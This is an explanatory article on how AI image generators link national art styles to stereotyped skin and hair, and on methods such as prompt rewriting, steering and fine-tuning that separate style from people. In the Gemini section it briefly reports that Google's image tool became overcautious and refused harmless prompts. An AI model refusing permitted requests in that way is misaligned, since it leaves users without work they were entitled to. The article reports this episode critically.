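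People within the same group also disagreed. Irish people living abroad objected more than those at home to repeated pictures of people drinking Guinness, because they associated the pictures with remarks they had heard as foreigners. The Nigerian group called only 3% of its pictures demeaning. The one rater who still lived in Nigeria, also the only woman, considered one portrait demeaning, while the two men, who lived abroad, did not object to it. In the South Korean group, only the youngest rater complained that pictures promoted double eyelids, a feature tied to the country's strict beauty standards.

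Swiss raters disagreed about a picture of "a person in Switzerland" wearing lederhosen, which are Bavarian. Two French-speaking raters gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the only German-speaking rater gave it 1. If people can miss the wrong clothing in a picture of their own country, outsiders are unlikely to notice that a picture misrepresents who lives there.

These groups are too small for the percentages to be estimates of national opinion, but the results do show that Swedes differ on whether they mind. A study of Swedish style should report the views of Black, Roma and brown-haired Swedes separately, because an average would mostly reflect people who match the type.

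### The defence of shorthand

There is a reasonable case for drawing the blond girl. A picture has to show someone, and no single person can represent ten million. A story has to establish its setting quickly, and fair hair helps readers recognise Sweden, as do the snow and the red wooden houses. Some participants in Kiden and colleagues' workshops disliked Western defaults but accepted that an ambiguous request needs some default, and asked only that it not always be the same one.

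The reply is that the harm comes from repetition. The table shows the chance that a child sees nobody who shares her colouring, given three hypothetical rates at which a generator draws such people. The calculation treats each character's appearance as independent of the others.

| Share of characters with her colouring | One character | One book with 4 characters | 20 such books |
|---|---|---|---|
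| 5% | 95% | 81% | 2% |
| 1% | 99% | 96% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 92% |

A single picture hardly distinguishes the three generators, so any one picture of a blond girl is defensible. The difference becomes clear after 20 books. If a generator draws characters who look like a girl outside the depicted type 5% of the time, almost every such girl has seen one by then. At 0.1%, almost none has.

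The assumption of independence is generous, because families in picture books tend to look alike. If everyone in a book shares the same colouring, 20 books amount to only 20 draws, and even at 5% about 36% of these children would see nobody like themselves. Matching a country's population on average is therefore not enough for a small minority. It also helps to mix people within a book. (Which share counts as fair is a separate question of benchmarks.)

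Mixing skin tones and hair types barely affects how easily readers recognise the country. If the houses, the snow and most of the neighbours already suggest Sweden, the heroine's hair doesn't have to. Recognisability best justifies using the typical look where a picture has room for only one tiny figure and no background, such as an icon on a language course. The justification is weakest for a ten-page story, which has plenty of room for other characters and a setting.

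### Google's Gemini Storybook

Gemini Storybook, which Google launched on 5 August 2025, raises these questions for parents. It turns a short request into a ten-page illustrated story that it can read aloud, in any of 45 languages, according to Publishers Weekly (2025). Creative Bloq reported that users can ask for a particular art style or upload reference pictures. Storyboard18's *Google's new "Storybook" AI tool creates illustrated stories, but with quirky results* (2025) lists claymation, comics and anime among the choices. Many users associate at least one of these styles, anime, with a country.

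The Society of Children's Book Writers and Illustrators called the app "fatally flawed" and "filled with racial bias". Its executive director, Sarah Baker, also objected to unsafe images, poor quality, a disregard for child development, and Google's use of artists' work without credit or payment. The statement gives no example of the racial bias and cites no test.

The specific evidence comes from one user, Laura Holmes, a former Google product manager. According to Publishers Weekly, she wrote on her blog that Storybook drew fair-skinned children unless she told it otherwise. Her account is credible, but she founded Wanderly, a competing storytelling app. Illustrators have an interest in the matter too. That doesn't make either of them wrong, but it is a reason to want a count of the skin tones Storybook draws. Google did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

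Other research supports Holmes indirectly. In Balestri's test, Google's models drew almost only white people by default. In a test by Mucher and colleagues, they gave Black people comparatively light skin. Neither study tested Storybook, and both used prompts for realistic pictures, so they don't show how Storybook draws people when a parent picks anime.

Animal characters avoid the problem of nationality and human skin tone, but a story about them may leave out girls unless someone asks for them. One parent told Publishers Weekly that Storybook had made her twins a sweet story about squirrel sisters, where the sex of the characters was specified. University of Washington (2026) researchers, whose study mentions Storybook, had six language models continue a story about a talking animal. Of the characters in the 23,800 responses, 41% were male, 2% were female and the rest were neutral or ungendered.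 The study tested gender in text, so it is not evidence of racial bias in pictures.

On this evidence, Storybook probably did draw light-skinned children by default when it launched, but no one has shown enough to justify calling it "filled with racial bias." It is unknown whether the chosen art style makes any difference, but researchers could easily test this by requesting the same story 100 times in each of several styles, without describing the child, and recording the heroine's skin and hair. They should count each book as one observation, because the pictures of the same girl within a book are not independent.

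They should also describe the child in some of the requests and check every page. Creative Bloq's reviewer found that characters sometimes looked different from scene to scene, so a girl drawn with dark skin on the first page may not have it on later ones. Uploading her photograph might not solve this, because the AI image editors that Seo and colleagues tested lightened the skin of most Black people in the portraits.

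Most parents in the North Carolina study accepted AI-generated pictures if people had written the text and educators, librarians or other experts had checked the images. Storybook meets neither condition. It also writes the story and delivers the finished book within seconds, so only the parent who requested it can notice that all the characters are blond.

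## Ways to separate the style from the people

The father in Malmö can change only his prompt. The developer controls the prompt rewriter, the guidance and the training pictures, so the father can't use several of the methods below unless a company adopts them.

### Describing the person and the picture separately

A user can leave out the country's name and describe what makes the style recognisable, such as the medium, the palette and the kind of line. The user can then describe the people in a separate sentence.

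| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Before | "A girl loses her first tooth, in Swedish style" |
| After | "A seven-year-old girl with dark brown skin and short, tightly coiled black hair shows her lost tooth to two friends, one with olive skin and straight brown hair, one with pale skin and red curls. Picture-book watercolour with thin ink outlines, pale washes and bare white paper. Use dusty red, ochre and grey-blue for houses and clothes, and keep everyone's skin and hair as described." |

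The new prompt describes the friends because the model would otherwise use its default for them, even if it drew the heroine correctly. The last sentence is meant to keep the ochre off their faces.

The longer prompt requires users to know what Swedish illustrators do, which "Swedish style" does not, and it leaves out any feature they can't name. A language model can help if the user asks only about medium, line, colour and composition, and deletes any mention of people from its answer. Some cues may remain even then. For example, the generator may lighten the girl's skin if the story is set in snow.

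The example is invented. The evidence that models follow such descriptions is mixed. In Lu's test of three older models, the requested skin tone appeared in only 56% to 61% of pictures. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, argue that words for dark skin change a picture a lot, while words for light skin change it little because captions seldom mention light skin. If they are right, the father's prompt should work better than a request for a pale woman in Nigerian style.

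Their evidence is indirect. Two earlier methods for adding variety, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, produced far too many dark-skinned people in their test. But ITI-GEN learns from reference photographs instead of relying on words for skin, so captions can't fully explain this. Lu's results also differed by model, so a user has to generate several pictures to find out which way a model errs.

### Ideogram's colour words

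Some developers publish vocabulary for describing skin. *Describing Skin Tones*, an undated guide from the image-generator company Ideogram, sorts colour words under ten headings for ethnic groups and regions. The words for Northern European, Nordic and Celtic people include "alabaster", "porcelain" and "snow", and those for South Asians include "cinnamon", "nutmeg" and "chai".

The list does give users more control than "light" and "dark" alone, because the guide adds words for depth ("deep", "fair") and undertone ("cool", "warm"). A parent who has tried "brown skin" without success could try "chestnut" or "warm bronze".

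But the headings also reinforce the association between ethnicity and skin colour. Every colour listed for Nordic people is pale, and none of those listed for African and Afro-Caribbean people are, so a user who wants a Swede with chestnut skin has to take the word from another group's list. Ideogram recommends pairing a group with a colour "to get the best results", and all eight sample prompts use the expected pairing, such as a Northern European fireman with a "fair ivory tone". In prompts like these, both the group and the colour reinforce the association.

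The lists overlap, which shows how artificial the division is. "Cinnamon" appears in slightly different forms under South Asian, Latin American and Native American skin, and "molasses" appears under both African and Oceanic. The simplest improvement would be a single list ordered from light to dark, without the ethnic headings.

Many of the guide's words for skin tone also name objects. "Snow", "bamboo" and "coconut husk" could add scenery to the picture, and "terra cotta" could tint a whole watercolour. The guide reports no tests, so it is unclear whether "alabaster" works any better than "very light skin". It also doesn't cover hair. For a drawing, plain words for skin tone and separate words for hair texture seem safer.

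### Adding variety automatically

Developers can also vary the people without asking the user. When a prompt doesn't describe the people's appearance, a prompt rewriter can add a different description each time, changing "a doctor" to "a South Asian doctor" for one picture and "a Black doctor" for the next.

Automatic variety can go wrong, as it did in Google's Gemini app. In early February 2024, Google let the app generate pictures of people with its Imagen 2 model. Users soon objected to pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and to what looked like a refusal to draw white people, as Gizmodo (2024) reported. Google had paused the feature by 22 February, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

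A day later, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained the episode in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users are all over the world, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan denied that Google had meant it to refuse pictures of any group. He doesn't specify whether the tuning changed the prompts, the image model or both, so the episode is evidence about automatically added variety in general, not about prompt rewriting alone.

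Raghavan also said that a request for football players or someone walking a dog may call for a range of people, but that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular cultural or historical context, should produce an accurate picture. This rule is hard to apply to a national style. If "in Swedish style" counts as a cultural context, the developer has a reason to make the generator draw blond people every time. If it doesn't, the prompt is as open as a request for someone walking a dog.

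The second reading is better because historical accuracy depends on a picture's subject, not its style. "A street in Edo in 1800" limits who is likely to be there, whether the user wants a woodblock print or a photograph. "A New York subway carriage, as a Japanese woodblock print" should show New Yorkers. Historical scenes can also be more varied than a modern viewer expects. For example, a scene at the sixteenth-century court of Benin could reasonably include a Portuguese trader.

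The user's wording should take priority over automatic variety and historical accuracy. If someone asks for a Black Viking queen, perhaps for a fantasy novel, the generator should not refuse because of the historical record. It should add variety only to details that the wording and the subject leave open. A prompt rewriter will sometimes misjudge which details those are, and developers can limit the damage by showing users the rewritten prompt and letting them correct it.

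Users of current systems typically can't turn prompt rewriting off. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* covers DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, with results for the last two collected in March and April 2026. Programmers can read the rewritten prompts through these systems' programming interfaces, but people who use the websites can't see them. Developers' technical documents use various names for the rewriting step, including "revision" and "enhancement".

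Rewriting prompts can also reduce variety. The researchers wrote 280 prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room", and added a place in 31 combinations of language and country or region. Rewritten prompts for the United States differed least from rewritten prompts that named no place. For non-Western places, the rewriters reused a narrow set of words across unrelated subjects.

To test whether those words affected the pictures, the researchers gave GPT-Image's original and rewritten prompts to two open models that have no rewriter. They concluded that the rewriting caused some of the stereotyping. This part of the study used only English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, and relied on a model's descriptions of the pictures instead of human ratings. The prompts named places, not styles, and the study did not measure skin or hair. Still,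 a developer who uses a rewriter to vary the people may get more uniform pictures of each country, as with the rewriter that kept adding "traditional".

Developers could instruct the rewriter not to use a country's name to describe the people when the name describes how to make the picture. This might prevent much of the problem with national styles.

### Letting the user set the mix

Nizam and Davis developed a form of prompt rewriting that lets the user choose the target mix of people. The target can be equal shares, a country's official figures or the user's own numbers. A language model writes a prompt for each group, and the system divides the pictures among the prompts to match the target. For example, a target of equal thirds would divide 30 pictures into ten each for light, medium and dark skin.

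They tested the method on headshots for 30 occupations, with 50 pictures per occupation before the change and 50 after. In one version of Stable Diffusion, people with the second-lightest Fitzpatrick type made up 69% of the pictures for high-status jobs. With a target of equal shares, their share fell to 27%, while the share with the two darkest types rose from under 2% to 30%. The method works without access to the image model's internals, and the language model adds at most half a second per prompt.

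Nizam and Davis's method would be easy to adapt to a national style. Every prompt would contain the same sentence about the watercolour, and only the sentence about the person would change. But they tested only photorealistic headshots, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether words about skin also changed the clothes, setting or expression. They also measured skin tone with the individual typology angle, which would give misleading results for many drawings.

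A more flexible system, described in *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026), lets users say in their own words what should vary. A language model writes a set of prompts that differ only in the requested way, and an unchanged image model generates images from them. Shown pictures for "people sitting at a table with laptops and books", one user wanted different laptops and camera angles, while another wanted to vary "people's ethnicity".

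Khanuja and colleagues trained the language model by rewarding variety in the requested feature and penalising pictures that no longer matched the original prompt. They also had to limit the length of the prompts, because the language model otherwise wrote overly detailed ones and the pictures began to differ in ways nobody had requested. Anyone who tries to vary the people but keep the style could have the same problem.

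On four open image models, the system produced 2.3 times as much variety in the requested feature as repeating the original prompt, while the match to that prompt fell by less than 2%. The researchers had also used the main measure of variety as a reward in training, which probably inflates the result, although two other measures rose as well. The published averages combine requests about people with all other requests, such as those about dog breeds and camera angles.

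Neither of these 2026 results shows whether skin or hair can change while a requested style stays the same. A match score for the whole prompt can stay high even if the brushwork changes. A better test would keep the style description fixed, vary the descriptions of skin and hair, and use two groups of raters. One group would record the people's skin tone and hair. The other would judge whether the style had changed, using copies of the pictures with the people covered. The second group would notice, for example, if asking for "dark brown skin" turned a pale watercolour into a richly coloured oil painting.

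### Steering the model while it draws

Fair Diffusion, an early method, changes the guidance and leaves the prompt alone. Ordinary guidance pushes each step of image generation towards the prompt. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) added a second push in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*. For "a photo of the face of a firefighter", the system steers towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse, with a 50% chance of each. A table lists which prompts need steering, and users can change both the table and the odds.

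The researchers tried this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on more than 150 occupations, which they split into those where the model generated too many women and those where it generated too many men. After steering, the median share of women in each group was within four percentage points of 50%. The layout of each picture stayed much the same, which would help someone who wants to keep a style. But the researchers measured only gender. Skin tone changed in an example with firefighters, but they did not count such changes.

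Nizam and Davis later measured its effect on skin tone. They grouped skin into light, medium and dark, took the difference between each group's share and one third, squared the three differences and added them up. A score of 0 means the three groups are equal in size, and 0.67 means everyone is in the same group.

| Method | High-status jobs | Middle-status jobs | Low-status jobs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
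| No correction | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 | 0.129 |
| EntiGen | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.535 | 0.378 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 | 0.335 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 | 0.086 |
| Nizam and Davis | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.030 |

Fair Diffusion worked well for middle-status jobs but worsened the skin-tone imbalance in low-status ones, where the model already drew many dark-skinned people. EntiGen, which adds fixed phrases to the prompt, made 93% of the people in low-status jobs dark-skinned. The same problem could arise with national styles, because steering that corrects the people in a Swedish picture may overshoot in a Nigerian one. Dividing the pictures among several prompts avoids some of this risk, since the size of each group no longer depends on the strength of the steering.

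Steering also requires access to the model's internal calculations. Users of closed systems such as ChatGPT don't have that.

### Training on pictures from each culture

If the training pictures taught the model a narrow type, better pictures might correct it. In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) recruited at least five people from each of China, India, Korea, Mexico and Nigeria to collect them. Each person had lived in their country for at least five years and contributed 20 to 30 pictures with captions, using Google searches or their own photographs. The resulting dataset, CCUB, has 150 to 200 pictures per country in nine categories, including food, architecture, clothing and "people and action".

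A collection this small is easy to check by hand, but a model can easily memorise it. Ordinary fine-tuning made Stable Diffusion reproduce training pictures, so Liu and colleagues added a penalty for copying them. They then used the original model's mistakes as counterexamples. For each collected picture, the unmodified model generated a version with the same layout, and training pushed the new model towards the collected picture and away from the generated one.

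In a survey, 51 people from the five countries ranked pictures from four versions of the model, with 1 being the best. The table shows the average ranks for three of the versions.

| Version | Represents the culture | Avoids stereotypes | Avoids offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 3.07 | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| Fine-tuned, with memorisation penalty | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| Full SCoFT method | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.78 |

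The improvement is large and consistent, but it concerns pictures of a country rather than pictures in its style. The survey did not ask separately about skin or hair. The full method may be poorly suited to correcting skin tone, because it compares pictures using a measure that Liu and colleagues chose partly because it ignores low-level differences such as colour.

A new training set can also replace one typical figure with another. If its pictures were spread evenly over the nine categories, each country would have only about 20 in "people and action". If 17 of the 20 women in a new Korean set had long, straight hair, the model would learn that type as it learned the old one, and guidance would exaggerate it. Collectors who live in the country can recognise a foreign cliché, but five friends from one university might still submit pictures of people much like themselves. To separate style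 from people, a set would need to show the same style with many different people, as in the webtoon converter whose developers deliberately varied skin tone.

Malakouti, Ghadiyaram and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Learning Cultural Vectors for Cross-Cultural Generation* that fine-tuning can exaggerate a culture. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately for each of 16 countries, subtracted the original model's weights from the new ones, and called the difference a cultural vector. Adding only 70% of that difference back to the original model gives a milder version of the change. GPT-4o scored the pictures for exaggeration from 1 to 5, where lower is better.

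| Version | Cultural match | Exaggeration | Exaggeration, new activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.44 | 2.28 | 2.35 |
| Full fine-tuning, AI-generated pictures | 4.49 | 2.39 | 2.78 |
| Full fine-tuning, real pictures | 3.73 | 2.40 | Not reported |
| 70% vector, AI-generated pictures | 4.56 | 2.00 | 2.44 |
| 70% vector, real pictures | 3.89 | 1.94 | 2.42 |

Full fine-tuning made the pictures fit the culture better but exaggerated it slightly more. The milder version improved both scores on activities like those in training, but on activities the model had not trained on, it also exaggerated a little more than the original model. A user's request is likely to be new to the model, so the last column is the better guide to ordinary use.

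These scores apply to whole pictures, so they don't isolate skin and hair. Reducing a vector's strength weakens everything in it at once, including clothes, objects and presumably faces. This can make a typical figure less extreme, but it doesn't separate that figure from the style.

In the SCoFT project, training worked best when Liu and colleagues adjusted the model through the first denoising step instead of the last. They inferred that cultural content takes shape early in the process and surface appearance later. A developer could therefore begin with a prompt that describes the people but names no country, and add the style word only in the later steps. This would probably protect face shape and hair texture better than skin tone, because the late steps could still change the colours. It would also weaken any style that depends on composition, such as the unusual cropping of Japanese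 prints.

### Tools that show users the choice

*DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2023) lets users steer the image generator themselves. It generates five pictures with Stable Diffusion and charts the apparent gender, race and age of the people in them. The user can then ask for equal shares, US population shares or particular groups, and the tool redraws the pictures with the same kind of steering as Fair Diffusion.

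In a study with 18 people from ten countries, no setting suited everyone. Five chose the US shares, five preferred to select groups themselves, and four couldn't decide between equal and US shares. One user from Kenya had given up making birthday posters of friends because image generators drew dark skin and facial features so badly, and called the tool "a game changer". An illustrator from Poland noticed that her own drawings included only people who looked like her, because she found their features easier to draw.

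Other participants objected to the idea. One feared that people would use the controls to make degrading pictures of minorities, and another that brands would edit pictures of their human models to look more diverse without diversifying their workforce. A third pointed out that the list of features to control could be endless. Editing also often made the people in the pictures look worse, and the race classifier, FairFace, made obvious mistakes. It does badly on drawn faces too, so its charts would be least reliable for the pictures in national styles.

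The tool drew the groups at random for each set of five pictures, which surprised users who expected each set to match the chosen shares. A group that makes up 13% of a population will be missing from about half of all random sets of five. One participant suggested setting the numbers in advance, as Nizam and Davis later did.

De Simone and colleagues also describe a case that comes close to separating style from people. A designer wanted pictures of a child doing a science experiment "in the style of a blobby illustration". When she asked for Black and South East Asian children, two of the five pictures showed South East Asian children as intended. A third showed someone who looked Asian but too old, a fourth was ambiguous, and in the fifth, smoke from a beaker seemed to have become a person's head. Five pictures from an old model can't establish a failure rate, but steering that works on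 photographs may fail on a loose drawing in which the model barely distinguishes faces from other shapes.

*Kahani* (Hamna, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that separates the drawing style from the characters in the prompt. The system makes illustrated stories for readers outside the West. A language model picks out cultural details in the user's request, writes the story and then writes a profile of each character. In one example, Preeti is a ten-year-old from an Indian hill town "with light brown skin and shoulder-length, straight dark hair". The language model then turns the profiles into prompts for SDXL, with the drawing style as a separate item at the end ("Kids illustration, Pixar style").

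This automates the separation recommended at the start of this section, but the published example leaves out some of the characters' features. The final image prompt describes Preeti's sweater, leggings and confident stride but omits her skin and hair. It mentions her friend Arjun's tan skin but not his curly brown hair. The image model therefore had to fill in Preeti's skin and hair from the rest of the prompt, including the name of the town. A developer could prevent this by copying the description of each character's skin and hair word for word into every prompt.

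Eighteen participants from India each compared two pairs of stories, with one story in each pair from Kahani and the other from ChatGPT with DALL-E 3. Kahani did better or equally well in 27 of the 36 comparisons. Some participants praised its skin and hair colours, and they noticed blond hair and white skin in the DALL-E pictures even though the stories had Indian names and places.

The ratings are weaker evidence than those comments. Kahani scored significantly better for the accuracy of cultural elements (p = 0.02), but not for its depiction of characters (p = 0.10). The two systems also used different image models and different stories, so the character profiles may not be the reason for Kahani's higher scores. One participant approved of a boy's complexion because it matched how boys in India look, but others from India might disagree.

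### Reference pictures and reviewers

A reference picture can convey a style that a user can't put into words. Two experienced participants in the study by De Simone and colleagues gave a picture they liked to a program that describes images, then used the description to write their prompts. If the picture shows a blond family, the description will probably mention them, so the user should delete that part before using the description in a prompt.

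When a system accepts the reference picture directly, it is harder to separate the style from the people in it. A landscape, a patterned border or an empty room in the right style would be safer than a portrait because it has no face or hair to copy. A second reference could show the person, although image editors have lightened the skin in portraits that users wanted to keep. These suggestions are inferred from how the systems work, not from a test. If the skin or hair comes out wrong, it is better to correct the prompt and start again than to make repeated edits, which can spoil the picture.

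Someone should still check the result, preferably several people from different groups, since the French-speaking Swiss raters in the study by Kiden and colleagues did not notice the Bavarian lederhosen. Raters across the study's eight evaluation groups repeatedly complained about inappropriate clothing, and several groups saw their country mixed up with others. For a Swedish picture book, a publisher might ask a Black Swede, a Roma Swede and a brown-haired Swede, as well as a blond one, to check the images.

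Reviewers need specific questions. Hamna and colleagues report that Kahani's participants tended to rate everything about a story higher if they liked it, and some couldn't explain their preference beyond "It just feels better". A reviewer who likes the watercolour style may not notice how the hair is drawn. It would help to ask whether each character's skin and hair match the description, whether they stay the same from page to page, and who is missing from the book. Reviewers need to see all the pages together to answer the last question.
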